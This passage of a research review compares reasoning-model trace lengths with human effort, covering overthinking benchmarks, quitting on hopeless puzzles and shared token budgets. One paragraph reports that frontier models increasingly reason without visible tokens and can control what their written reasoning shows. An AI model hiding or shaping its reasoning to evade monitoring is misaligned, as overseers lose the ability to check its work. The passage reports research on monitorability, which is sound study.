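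These results make it less likely that models only repeat reasoning lengths they learned for familiar puzzles. Davidson acknowledges that models may have learned a more general habit of reasoning longer about close comparisons.

Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, found no general match between reasoning length and human response times on another kind of judgement without a right answer. They used data from 60 Italian speakers who saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, such as *enfi* and *mavinchi*, was closer to it in meaning. Another 60 people did the reverse, matching an invented word to one of two real ones. R1 and o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, did both tasks with two versions of the prompt.

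That gave eight correlations between tokens and response times. Only one, 0.28 for o4-mini, was statistically reliable, and one such result in eight could easily be luck. R1's correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.21. Each experiment had only 50 items, which could hide a modest correlation, but hardly one as strong as 0.57. The evidence of a resemblance was slightly stronger for o4-mini on another measure, as it wrote more in the second experiment when people's choices were more evenly split.

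The models may not have been able to detect what made these items hard. People seem to judge an invented word partly by fragments that resemble real ones, but a model receives the word already cut into tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, cuts *mesetta* into "mes" and "etta", which preserves a real Italian suffix, but it breaks *silargloipe* into four pieces that carry no such clue. When both options were invented words, R1 agreed with the participants no more often than chance. A slur, by contrast, is as easy for a model to detect as for a person. Trace length can follow human difficulty only when the model can detect what makes the problem hard for people.

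### Whether token counts measure effort

A token count also captures some kinds of difficulty better than others. In *Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied problems in which a model has to follow a simple machine through a series of states. The trace length that gave the best chance of a correct answer grew with the number of moves, but not with the number of states the machine could be in. In the earlier cups problem, more swaps would call for a longer trace, but more possible arrangements would not.

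Counting steps in this way could explain much of the match with people. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers from scratch on worked derivations and calls the correlation between trace length and difficulty "brittle".

A more serious difficulty is that models can reason without writing any tokens, and stronger models can do more of this reasoning inside their layers. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first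 stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

A short trace from a recent model could mean that the problem was easy, that the model stopped before solving it, or that it did most of the reasoning in its layers without writing it out. Most of the comparisons with human response times used R1, gpt-oss and other models much less capable than today's best. As models do more reasoning without writing it out, the match between trace length and human response times may weaken, even if the same problems are hard for both models and people.

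Token counts are still useful as a rough measure of how much computation a model added by writing. The safest comparison is between one model's token counts on the same problem under different conditions, because the computation they don't capture is then less likely to change. Comparing different models, or different generations of models, is much riskier. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* suggests that measuring how many layers each token draws on might come closer to effort than counting tokens.

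Human response times are also imperfect because, as Davidson points out, they combine time spent on reading, attention and hand movement with any deliberation.

### Why a correlation can't reveal a price

Even perfect measures of effort would leave the main question open. In the earlier worked example, a solver's chance of success after $n$ tokens was $1 - e^{-n/k}$, where $k$ is the difficulty of the problem. Suppose solvers A and B each choose the length that maximizes their expected score, where a correct answer earns 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001 for A and 0.00001 for B. Solver C has no token penalty and makes no trade-off. It follows a fixed rule of writing $5k$ tokens, which makes it right 99% of the time.

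| Difficulty $k$ | A: 0.0001 per token | B: 0.00001 per token | C: fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 460 | 690 | 500 |
| 200 | 780 | 1,240 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 1,290 | 2,210 | 2,000 |
| 800 | 2,020 | 3,860 | 4,000 |

The logarithms of any two of these solvers' efforts correlate above 0.999. If A were a person and C a model, their efforts would match almost perfectly, although one is economising and the other has no reason to. A correlation across problems can show difficulty registration, meaning that both systems do more on harder problems. It can't show that both treat effort as an equal drawback, or that the model treats it as a drawback at all.

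The example also bears on Hu and Wang's result. A and B could be one model at two effort settings, with the higher setting acting like a lower cost of reasoning. Their reasoning lengths would match human response times equally well. An unchanged match is therefore what we would expect from a model that weighs costs, and it gives no reason to think that training has fixed the allocation.

Human response times and reasoning length can follow the same pattern of difficulty on different scales, as they do in Davidson's data. People took 31% longer on posts with the same slur, while Qwen 3.5 9B's reasoning traces were 306% longer, yet average response times and trace lengths were still strongly correlated. The difference in scale doesn't measure the cost of effort either, because seconds and tokens are different units and the model may simply need more steps to make the same comparison.

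In the chess study, Russek and colleagues could connect thinking time to a cost because they measured that cost separately. The comparisons between people and reasoning models don't measure a cost separately or vary what a correct answer is worth.

Solvers A and C do behave differently on problems that are hard enough. At $k = 8{,}000$, A writes only 1,800 tokens because a longer attempt is unlikely to be worthwhile, while C writes 40,000. How long a solver persists once a problem has proved difficult is therefore more informative than whether it slows down for difficult problems. Wang found that people and models differ in this persistence on ARC puzzles.

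## Overthinking, underthinking and when to give up

When a problem proves difficult, a solver can reason for too long or stop too soon. Researchers call these errors overthinking and underthinking. To recognise either, they need some idea of how long the solver should have reasoned.

### Errors measured against the best length

In the earlier worked example, a correct answer was worth 1, each token carried a penalty of 0.0001, and the best length for a problem with $k = 1{,}000$ was about 2,300 tokens. A solver that writes 4,000 tokens overthinks, because the extra 1,700 add a penalty of 0.17 and raise its chance of success by only 8 percentage points. A solver that stops at 1,000 tokens underthinks, because it avoids a penalty of 0.13 but lowers its chance of success by 27 percentage points. Whether a given length is too long or too short depends on the penalty per token. If the penalty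 were a tenth as large, the best length would be 4,600 tokens, and 4,000 would be slightly too short.

Most models have no stated penalty per token, so researchers usually judge reasoning length by accuracy alone. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces from six open-weight models at regular intervals and made the model answer 16 times from each cut. For each trace, they found the earliest point with the highest accuracy. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after that point, and accuracy was 9.03 points lower at the end of the trace than at that point.

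This method can exaggerate the loss because it picks the best of many noisy measurements. Suppose a model's true accuracy were 50% at each of 30 cuts. With 16 answers per cut, the best cut would score about 75% by luck, and accuracy would seem to fall 25 points by the end. Chance variation is greatest when accuracy is near 50%, which may partly explain why the measured loss was 17 points on graduate-level science questions but under 2 on a set of mathematics problems that the models usually solved.

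The best stopping point in hindsight also differs from the best length a solver could choose with the information it has at the time. When the same model answered the same question twice, the share of tokens after the best stopping point differed by 20 percentage points on average. A model can't predict this share while it is writing, so some of those tokens were a reasonable precaution.

### The first studies

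*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to overthinking with a very easy sum. Early reasoning models used 1,953% more tokens on it than conventional models, or about 20 times as many. One reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, reached the answer after 39 tokens but continued to 901, solving the sum 13 times, including once in binary and once in Roman numerals.

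The same habit appeared on ordinary mathematics problems. When QwQ or DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer, its first solution was already right more than 92% of the time. Both models wrote more tokens on harder problems but produced more solutions on easier ones, where rechecking was least likely to help. R1 averaged 4.6 solutions on the easiest two levels of one test and 3.9 on the hardest two.

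A month later, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) described the opposite error in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They split traces wherever the model changed its approach, often at a word such as "alternatively". Wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and contained 418% more changes of approach. In one example, QwQ dropped its first approach, which could have solved the problem, after 411 tokens. It then tried 24 others and finished with a guess after 7,681 tokens.

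To find out how common this was, they gave two other models the correct answer and asked whether each approach could have led to it. The models approved at least one approach in more than 70% of wrong responses. That figure is probably too high, because in a check the models wrongly approved about 18% of bad approaches. If such mistakes were independent, a response with ten bad approaches would have an 87% chance of having at least one approved.

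Wang, Liu and colleagues provided better evidence by intervening on QwQ. They lowered the probability of words that introduce a new approach, so that the model stayed with each one for longer. Its accuracy on difficult problems rose without retraining, so at least some of its switching between approaches had been premature.

A model can overthink and underthink in the same long trace by writing too much overall but too little on the one approach that would have worked. The trace's total length therefore can't show which error the model made.

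### Scoring both errors together

A developer can easily reduce overthinking by making a model underthink. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, therefore combined a test of each. The overthinking part has 1,460 easy questions, such as how many centimetres there are in a metre. A correct answer that uses $n$ reasoning tokens scores

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{n}{1{,}000}\right)$$

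and a wrong answer scores zero. The underthinking part has 610 puzzles and competition problems, and its score is simply accuracy. For the puzzles, the researchers chose types on which a small model with reasoning beat a much larger one without it by more than 10 points. If $O$ and $U$ are the two scores, the combined score is

$$F = \frac{2OU}{O + U}$$

which stays close to the lower of the two.

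| Model | Reasoning tokens on easy questions | Overthinking score | Accuracy on hard problems | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning on | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning off | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 |

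The scoring in effect deducts 0.001 per token on easy questions and nothing on hard ones. Qwen3-235B scores so low with reasoning on because its average trace exceeds the 1,000-token cut-off, and a higher cut-off would have raised its score. The underthinking score has a different weakness, because a model that reasons at length but fails for lack of ability scores the same as one that stops too soon.

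Methods for shortening traces usually reduced overthinking but worsened underthinking. For example, training Qwen3-8B with Aggarwal and Welleck's L1 method cut its reasoning on easy questions by 45% but lowered its accuracy on hard problems by 13 points. Of the six combinations of model and method tested, only one shortened traces on easy questions without losing accuracy on hard ones.

They also found that irrelevant features of a question could lengthen the reasoning. Each irrelevant option in a multiple-choice question added about 42 tokens. Questions with numerical answers got longer traces even when they asked for a simple fact, and for four of the five models tested, the extra reasoning did not improve accuracy. In discussing the match with human response times, Vankov and colleagues suspected that models partly follow templates, and these findings support that suspicion.

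These scores are for models from 2025. In October 2026, Guan, Li and colleagues turned their measurements into a newer benchmark, OTBench, but it covers only overthinking.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Reasoning past the right answer wastes tokens, but a bigger problem is that the model may end with a wrong answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon et al., 2026) calls this extra reasoning "verbose" if the model keeps the right answer and "harmful" if it ends with a wrong one. The researchers cut off the reasoning of small vision-language models after each step and made them answer. If each model had stopped the first time its forced answer was right, accuracy would have been nearly 10 points higher on average.

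That gain requires the answer key. A model that switched at random between two answers, one of them correct, would get full marks, because this procedure counts it as having stopped when it was right. Caldarella and colleagues reply that random switching should be most common on multiple-choice questions, but harmful reasoning occurred on 11% of those and 24% of free-answer questions. This is a fair point, although the free-answer questions may also have been harder. The same models were usually more accurate with their full reasoning than with none, so reasoning helped on average even though it turned some correct answers into wrong ones.

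A reasoning trace can also move away from the correct answer and later return to it, which *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) calls "detour success", so treating every departure as harmful would overstate the harm.

The more direct test is to vary the token budget. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) forced a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to reason for between 500 and 16,000 tokens on 60 AIME problems. Accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. They report that beyond 7,000 tokens the model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. In one case it correctly counted 220 arrangements, then reasoned that it might have overcounted and changed its answer to 198.

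The rise in accuracy is convincing, but the fall is not, because 0.9 points is only about half a problem out of 60. The counts of changed answers also don't fit the accuracies. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, Zhou and colleagues count 18 more answers changing from right to wrong than from wrong to right. That should lower accuracy on 60 problems by 30 points, yet their reported accuracy rises by about one point.

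The effect of reasoning varies among newer models. *PointerBench* (2026) tests whether models can point to the right place on a screen. Moving from no reasoning to low effort raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 51.6% to 70.8% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 68.7% to 66.9%. Claude's score then rose to 72.2% at medium effort, so the drop at low effort was not a reason to stop reasoning early.

### Why extra reasoning might cause errors

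The simplest explanation is that mistakes accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and nothing corrects the mistakes, a 100-step solution has a 37% chance of being entirely right. An early mistake can also cause a long trace. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that most failures begin early and that wrong traces then continue for many more steps, each plausible given the original mistake. Cutting such a trace short would save tokens but wouldn't correct the answer.

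Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that the chance of a mistake itself grows as a trace gets longer. A model uses attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones, to look up the current state of the problem. In their account, a longer trace spreads attention more thinly and makes the right information harder to retrieve. They write the chance of an error at step $d$ as

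$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma\,\frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}}$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the initial error rate and the second term is the growth. On puzzles that require a sequence of exact moves, GPT-4o's accuracy was 78% at 10 moves, 34% at 30 and below 10% beyond 50. A constant error rate that gave 78% at 10 moves would give 47% at 30 and 29% at 50. A rate that starts at 2% and grows by 0.1 points per step fits much better.

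The theory's explanation of the errors is less well supported than its fit to the data. Puzzles with more moves are harder to solve as well as longer to write out, so these results don't show that writing more about the same puzzle lowers accuracy. Guo, Wu and Yiu estimate that the measured spread of attention accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors, and they did not separately measure the process that would have to account for the rest. They also limit the theory to tasks that require exact tracking of a changing state.

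Another possibility is that longer reasoning distracts the model, giving it more chances to bring in something irrelevant or reinterpret what it has already read correctly. Caldarella and colleagues examined 4,842 traces that lost a right answer and found mostly faulty logic and misreadings of the image, with few calculation errors. The irrelevant options in *OptimalThinkingBench* show that distractions can lengthen a trace, but not that the extra length makes the answer worse.

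Finally, a model may get stuck in a loop of expressing doubt. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1. Its wrong answers contained twice as many words like "wait" and "hmm" as its right ones. Inserting a single "wait" into traces that had none raised the probability of another about a hundredfold over the next 20 tokens.

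When they suppressed these words, responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter, but accuracy barely changed. If self-doubt had been causing many of the wrong answers, accuracy should have risen. The loops seem to have been mainly a sign that this model was already failing, and they did the most damage by using up the token limit before it could answer.

### Solved and failed attempts at the same puzzle

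All these comparisons of right and wrong answers are confounded by problem difficulty, because hard problems lead to both longer traces and more errors. Han-yu Wang tried to remove this confound by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem, in people and in models. Wang separates difficulty registration from deliberation allocation, which is how a solver distributes further effort after encountering difficulty.

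Wang reanalysed the data that de Varda and colleagues had released, together with the original human records. The main test used 400 ARC puzzles, with 4,091 human attempts and 1,637 attempts by six reasoning models. In slightly simplified form, the analysis fits

$$\log t = \text{puzzle} + \text{solver} + \beta c + \beta_{\text{LRM}}\,(c \times m)$$

where $t$ is the person's time or the model's number of reasoning tokens, $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $m$ is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The puzzle term removes whatever makes a puzzle slow for everybody. The slope $\beta$ shows how much longer people's successful attempts are than their failed ones, and $\beta_{\text{LRM}}$ is the model slope minus the human slope.

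People took about 27% longer on successful attempts than on failed attempts at the same puzzle, while models' successful traces were about 24% shorter than their failed ones. These figures come from Wang's separate analyses of the two groups, which gave slopes of +0.24 for people and −0.27 for models. In the joint analysis, the difference in slopes was −0.66 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50). This is larger than the gap between the separate slopes because the joint analysis assumes that each puzzle lengthens human times and model traces in the same proportion.

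The human records also show how many times people edited their grids. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people apparently gave up quickly while others worked hard without success. Adjusting for the number of edits cut the human slope by about half. Part of the original slope may therefore reflect the work of building the grid, which someone who has found the rule still has to do and someone who gives up doesn't.

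Failed model traces also differ in wording. On the ARC puzzles, they contained 0.43 more hedging words, such as "wait" or "hmm", per 1,000 characters than successful traces of the same length. On a relational reasoning task, Wang found no reliable difference in hedging, but the share of repeated five-word phrases was 7.4 percentage points higher in failed traces. Repetition may be a better general sign of failure than length. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) compared traces on logic problems that one model solved and another failed, and found that the wrong traces were about half as long as the right ones but more repetitive.

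The result held less clearly on the other tasks. On intuitive judgements about physical and social situations, the slopes again had opposite signs, with a difference of −0.41, but the human slope alone was not statistically reliable. On the relational task, the separate slopes were positive for both people (+0.42) and models (+0.31), meaning that successful attempts were longer for both. The joint analysis still gave a difference of −0.97, but only because the model slope became negative. It estimated how long each problem should take largely from the human data, which greatly outnumbered the model data. Each model also made only five to eight errors on this task, so the task provides little evidence about how models fail.

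Even for the ARC puzzles, the data contain only one output per model for each puzzle, so Wang could not compare a model's successes with its own failures on the same puzzle. The model slope instead comes from comparing different models on the same puzzle. If a puzzle is harder for QwQ than for R1, that alone may lead QwQ to write more and fail. The human records don't identify the participants, so the human slope may similarly reflect patient people who both take longer and succeed more often. The study establishes a difference between people and models as groups, but not how any one person or model decides to stop.

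### When a good solver should give up

Both the earlier worked example and Brehm's theory predict that effort will drop sharply when success is too unlikely to justify it. People's quick failures with few edits seem to fit this prediction, but the models' behaviour doesn't. QwQ-32B failed 380 of the 400 puzzles, and its failed traces were far longer than its successful ones. Among models with enough data to compare, failed traces were longer in nearly every difficulty band.

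However, a rational solver can still spend longer on its failures than on its successes. Suppose a solver can't solve half of a set of puzzles, and on the rest it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the answer with each token. Unlike the solver in the earlier example, it recognises the answer when it finds it. It earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 0.0001 points for each token it uses. The longer it works without success, the more likely it is that the puzzle is impossible. It should give up once the chance that the puzzle is solvable falls below 10%, which happens after about 2,200 tokens. Its failures therefore all take about 2,200 tokens, while its successes average about 725.

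An ideal solver would therefore also have longer failures than successes, so the sign of Wang's model slope can't show that models persist too long. A better test is whether models give up at a different point when the penalty per token changes. With a tenth of the penalty, the ideal solver should continue for about 4,600 tokens, and with no penalty it should never give up. The usual training reward doesn't penalise tokens, so models that persist on hopeless puzzles may be doing what it favours.

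The reward is also the same for a wrong answer and an admission of failure, as Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knowing When to Quit*. They gave five models puzzles that require combining several numbers to reach a target. Without special instructions, the models essentially never declined to answer, even when most of their answers were wrong. When the prompt encouraged Qwen3-32B to admit failure, it still answered many puzzles that it usually got wrong, and it used two to three times as many tokens on those attempts as when it admitted failure.

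The researchers then changed the reward to +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds 50%. Models rarely refuse on their own, so the researchers also turned failed attempts into training examples that ended in a refusal. Among the puzzles each model failed to solve, the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of refusing fell from 65.5% to 7.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 78.6% to 1.0% for Qwen3-14B. The researchers report that the models still solved the puzzles within their ability.

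Models can therefore learn to refuse to answer when the reward favors it, but this isn't quite the same as learning to save effort. The artificial refusals kept the failed reasoning up to the final answer, and a refusal earned the same reward after 500 tokens as after 5,000. A model could earn that reward by reasoning to the end and then withholding its answer.

### Testing whether training causes the persistence

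GRPO's bias towards long wrong answers could also help explain why wrong answers are longer. The best direct evidence is that wrong answers became much shorter when Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the division by length. But the bias can't easily be the whole explanation, because Wang found that DeepSeek-V3, which writes no separate reasoning trace, also wrote longer outputs when it was wrong on the relational task.

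A stronger test would train the same base model twice, once with the division and once without it. Each version would attempt the same puzzles many times, so researchers could compare the lengths of its successes and failures on each puzzle. If the gap in length shrank without the division, the bias would be one cause of the gap. Training a third version with a penalty on tokens would show whether it learned to give up, and whether a higher penalty made it give up sooner.

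Researchers would still need to know whether the long attempts were worth making. Wang proposes randomly assigning different token budgets to repeated attempts by the same model at the same puzzle, then measuring

$$p(\text{correct} \mid \text{do}(B = b),\ \text{model},\ \text{puzzle})$$

where $B$ is the budget and "do" means that the experimenter sets it. If accuracy keeps rising with the budget, long failures are part of a strategy that pays off on other attempts. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, the extra reasoning is waste.

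Cutting short the traces of solved puzzles could also help to show whether they are useful search or padding. Wang simulated both possibilities in a supplement to an earlier version of the study. If the whole trace is useful search, most of the success disappears unless the model keeps nearly all of it. If much of the trace is padding, the model can lose a large part and still answer correctly. The simulation only illustrates these predictions, and real traces could mix search and padding in proportions that vary between puzzles.

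## Dividing one budget among several problems

Most of the experiments described so far gave each problem its own budget, so a model could keep working on a problem it couldn't solve without leaving less for the others. If a model treats reasoning as costly, it should reason less about each problem when several share a budget, and use that budget where it helps most.

### A two-problem example

The two problems from the earlier example have $k = 1{,}000$ and $k = 4{,}000$. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, a solver that works on each problem separately writes about 2,300 tokens on the easier one and 3,700 on the harder one, or 6,000 in all. The table gives the expected score for four ways of dividing 20% or 80% of that total between the two problems, with each right answer worth one point.

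| Division of the budget | 1,200 tokens | 4,800 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Best split | 0.70 | 1.37 |
| Equal split | 0.59 | 1.36 |
| Usual lengths, easier problem first | 0.70 | 1.36 |
| Usual lengths, harder problem first | 0.26 | 1.27 |

With 1,200 tokens to divide between two problems, the best split leaves none for the harder one. A solver that keeps to its usual lengths does just as well if the easier problem comes first. If the harder problem comes first, the solver uses all the tokens on it and scores little more than a third of what it could have. With 4,800 tokens, the division matters much less.

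### Six problems under one budget

In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of this kind on six models released by mid-2026. They built 50 contests each in Olympiad-style mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. Each contest has three easy problems, two medium ones and one hard one, in random order. The model receives all six problems and the total budget at once, and can work on the problems in any order.

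The researchers measured how many tokens or actions each model used on these contests without a limit, then set the budget at 20% of that (strong pressure) or 80% (moderate pressure). In contests without tools, the budget counted output tokens. In contests with tools, it counted actions such as running a program, and the model was shown how many it had left. Reasoning between actions didn't count toward the budget, so only the contests without tools directly test how models ration reasoning.

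To measure what each model could do, the researchers also gave it every problem alone, five times at each of five budget levels. They used the success rates to work out, in hindsight, the best division of each contest's budget, which served as one baseline. A second baseline gave each problem one sixth of the budget.

The six models, two settings, two levels of pressure and three subjects make 72 comparisons. The hindsight division scored higher than the model in 71 and tied in one. The tie came from Claude Opus 4.8 on mathematics with tools, where the budget was a single action, which left almost nothing to divide. Without tools, the hindsight division averaged 1.16 more correct answers per contest. In programming under strong pressure, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 1.38 problems on average, compared with 3.12 for the hindsight division.

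Under moderate pressure without tools, the equal split also beat three of the six models according to Wang and colleagues' summary, but four according to their detailed results. Under strong pressure, an equal share could be too small to be useful, such as GPT-5.5's share of six tokens in abstract reasoning.

Ten annotators read the transcripts to find out why models missed problems that the hindsight division would have given part of the budget to. In contests with tools under strong pressure, the most common cause for four of the six models was that they had used up the budget on other problems, which explained 42% to 95% of those models' misses. In one contest, an additional model, DeepSeek-Chat, used all ten of its actions on a single program that still failed. It never attempted the other five problems, although it had solved four of them in two actions each when given them one at a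 time.

Under moderate pressure, the most common cause of misses for four models was stopping after partial progress, which accounted for 38% to 67% of them. The model would start a problem it had solved when given that problem alone, then leave it without submitting an answer. This is a form of underthinking, and a larger budget doesn't fix it.

The researchers also checked whether putting six problems in one prompt confused the models. When they showed two of the models all six problems but asked for only one answer, accuracy fell by just 1.1 percentage points on average. A more serious limitation is that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ran with their reasoning turned off, because their interfaces don't reveal it. The results from these two models are therefore weak evidence about how reasoning models divide their effort.

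### Whether hindsight sets an unfair standard

The score of 71 out of 72 is less impressive than it looks. The hindsight division uses success rates that the model couldn't have known during the contest, so even an excellent planner would usually lose to it. It also benefits from luck, because it picks the best of several noisy measurements. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 50% at each of three budget levels, and each level is measured with five runs, the highest of the three measured rates will average about 68%.

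The equal split in *R³-Bench* also benefits from hindsight, even though dividing a budget equally requires no knowledge of the problems. Wang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the 25 single-problem runs had reached the right answer within one sixth of the budget, rather than rerunning the models with that limit. If a model had a 10% chance of doing so on each run, the problem would still earn a full point 93% of the time.

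Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, provide a fairer comparison. They gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with a single token budget and a point value beside each question. They then tested an equal split, which uses no information about the questions, by giving the models each question separately with its share of the tokens. On five-question exams, the models scored 2.6 percentage points higher when they divided the budget themselves. On ten-question exams, the two methods were about even. On 20-question exams, all seven models did worse with the shared budget, by an average of 5.0 percentage points, though some of that loss may come from handling 20 questions in one prompt.

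Wang and colleagues also tested two simple scheduling rules in live contests, without hindsight. The first made the model take one action on every problem before taking a second on any. The second added a limit on rechecking an unchanged answer. They tried both rules on three models with tools, under strong pressure. At least one rule beat the model's own scheduling in six of the nine combinations of model and subject.

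Choosing the better of two rules after seeing the results overstates their benefit, but in programming both rules helped all three models. The first rule raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average from 2.60 to 4.10, about two thirds of the way to the hindsight score of 4.90. In abstract reasoning, though, the first rule cut Hy-3's score from 1.22 to 0.48. Wang and colleagues suggest that running a program gives useful evidence about whether more work will help, while a quick check in the other subjects often doesn't.

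Other systems predict which questions should get more tokens before the model attempts them. *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that dividing tokens by predicted difficulty beats an equal split when the budget is moderate. Wan and colleagues report that their shadow-price method improves most on equal budgets when tokens are scarce. So at least some of the information needed to divide a budget better is available in advance. Hindsight exaggerates the gap between what models can do and what they achieve under a shared budget, but it doesn't account for the whole gap.

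The gap may arise partly because models are poor at predicting their own token use. In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) asked 20 models to plan how to spend a token budget on pools of about 30 problems. The budget was half of what the model had used when it attempted them all. Each plan listed the problems to attempt, their order and the tokens for each. A score of 0 matches a random order, and 1 matches perfect hindsight.

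The plans averaged 0.10 when only the total budget was binding. The average fell to −0.60 when the allotment for each problem was also binding, because a plan got no credit for a problem if the allotment was smaller than the number of tokens the model had originally used on it. Part of this drop comes from the stricter rule, which the random baseline didn't have to follow. But replacing the models' allotments with equal shares recovered 57% of the drop, so allotments based on the models' estimates did worse than an equal split.

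### Working through the questions in order

In Fan and colleagues' exams, the models mostly worked through the questions in the printed order (a correlation of 0.68). On 20-question exams, a question's position correlated at −0.48 with the number of tokens it received, so later questions tended to get fewer. Point values, which the researchers assigned at random from 1 to 15, correlated with tokens at only 0.11. *R³-Bench* found the same pattern in accuracy, with every model doing worse on the last problem than on the first when it had no tools.

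This habit of following the printed order can lower a model's score. Fan and colleagues made the hardest questions worth the fewest points and printed them first. The two strongest models, both versions of DeepSeek-V4, still largely kept to the printed order and scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the easy, high-scoring questions came first. Most of the other models lost little or nothing. The three Qwen models in particular departed further from the printed order.

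The models adjusted somewhat when more questions shared the budget. When the exam grew from 5 questions to 20 with the same budget, the five smaller models did substantial work on an average of 8.1 questions instead of 4.0, which suggests that they did less work on each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash barely adjusted, working on 4.5 questions out of 10 and 4.7 out of 20. Telling the smaller models to plan how they used the budget raised the share of questions they worked on in the longest exams from 40% to 54%, but didn't direct their effort towards the questions worth more points.

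This is weak evidence for the third of the five behaviours that would suggest an effort cost, which is reasoning less on one task when other tasks share the same token budget. The models used fewer tokens on each question, but hardly favoured the questions where tokens would help most.

Models may also lose track of how many tokens they have used. Carlon and colleagues found signs that a model registers a token limit at the start but doesn't keep track of it afterwards. In 27 of 36 comparisons in *R³-Bench*, models came proportionally closer to the hindsight division with tools than without. They could see their remaining budget when they had tools, but the tools also changed how they solved the problems. Adding a running token count to the contests without tools would separate the two explanations. If models still followed the printed order, losing track of the budget couldn't be the main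 cause.

Training may also matter, because the usual reward scores each problem separately, so a model never gains by leaving one problem to save tokens for another. Training on groups of problems with a shared budget, as in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, would reward that choice.

### Adapting to one problem and choosing between several

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, reach a more favourable conclusion about models. They argue that resource rationality, the best use of limited thinking resources, emerges without any reward for saving tokens. They tested DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Qwen3 on 3,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle presents a series of trials in which 3 to 16 variables are each on or off. Two of the variables determine the result of every trial through a known rule, and the model must identify them.

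A solver can test one pair at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials and cross off the pairs that each one rules out. The models mostly tested pairs when there were few variables and shifted towards crossing pairs off as the number of variables grew. They shifted less, or hardly at all, when the rule was XOR, under which the result is positive if exactly one of the two variables is on.

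Hu and colleagues consider this sensible because crossing off is less efficient under XOR. With 16 variables, there are 120 possible pairs. If half the variables are on, a positive result under AND, which requires both variables to be on, leaves only 28 pairs, while a result under XOR leaves 56 or 64. But a negative result under AND leaves 92, so the advantage depends on using the positive trials first. The researchers didn't measure how much reasoning each method required, so they can't show that the models chose the one that required less.

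R1's responses also grew longer with more variables and more trials. Their length tracked difficulty, but the same would be true of a solver with no reason to save tokens. Hu and colleagues suggest that the length may instead reflect how hard it is for a model's attention to keep track of intermediate results.

Even if Hu and colleagues' interpretation is right, it doesn't conflict with the results on shared budgets, because their experiment set no shared budget and so couldn't test how a model divides one. The solver in the two-problem example writes 2,300 tokens on one problem and 3,700 on the other, which are the best lengths for each at the assumed price. It would look resource-rational in any test that used one problem at a time, yet it wastes a small shared budget whenever the harder problem comes first. A solver can adapt to a single problem by responding only to that problem, but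 to divide a budget it also has to account for what the same tokens could achieve elsewhere.

### How people divide their time

People don't always make that comparison either. In *Discretionary task interleaving*, Payne, Duggan and Neth (2007) gave people a fixed time to make words from two sets of letters and let them switch between the sets whenever they liked. People switched often and spent more time on the set that yielded more words. But the ease of the other set had little effect on when they switched, and being told how much each set could yield also had little effect.

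Payne and colleagues explain this with a rule from research on how animals search for food. The searcher's estimate of how good a place is falls steadily with time and rises with each find, and the searcher leaves when the estimate drops too low. People following this rule stay longer with the richer task without comparing the two. The researchers also found that, contrary to the rule, people tend to switch just after finding a word.

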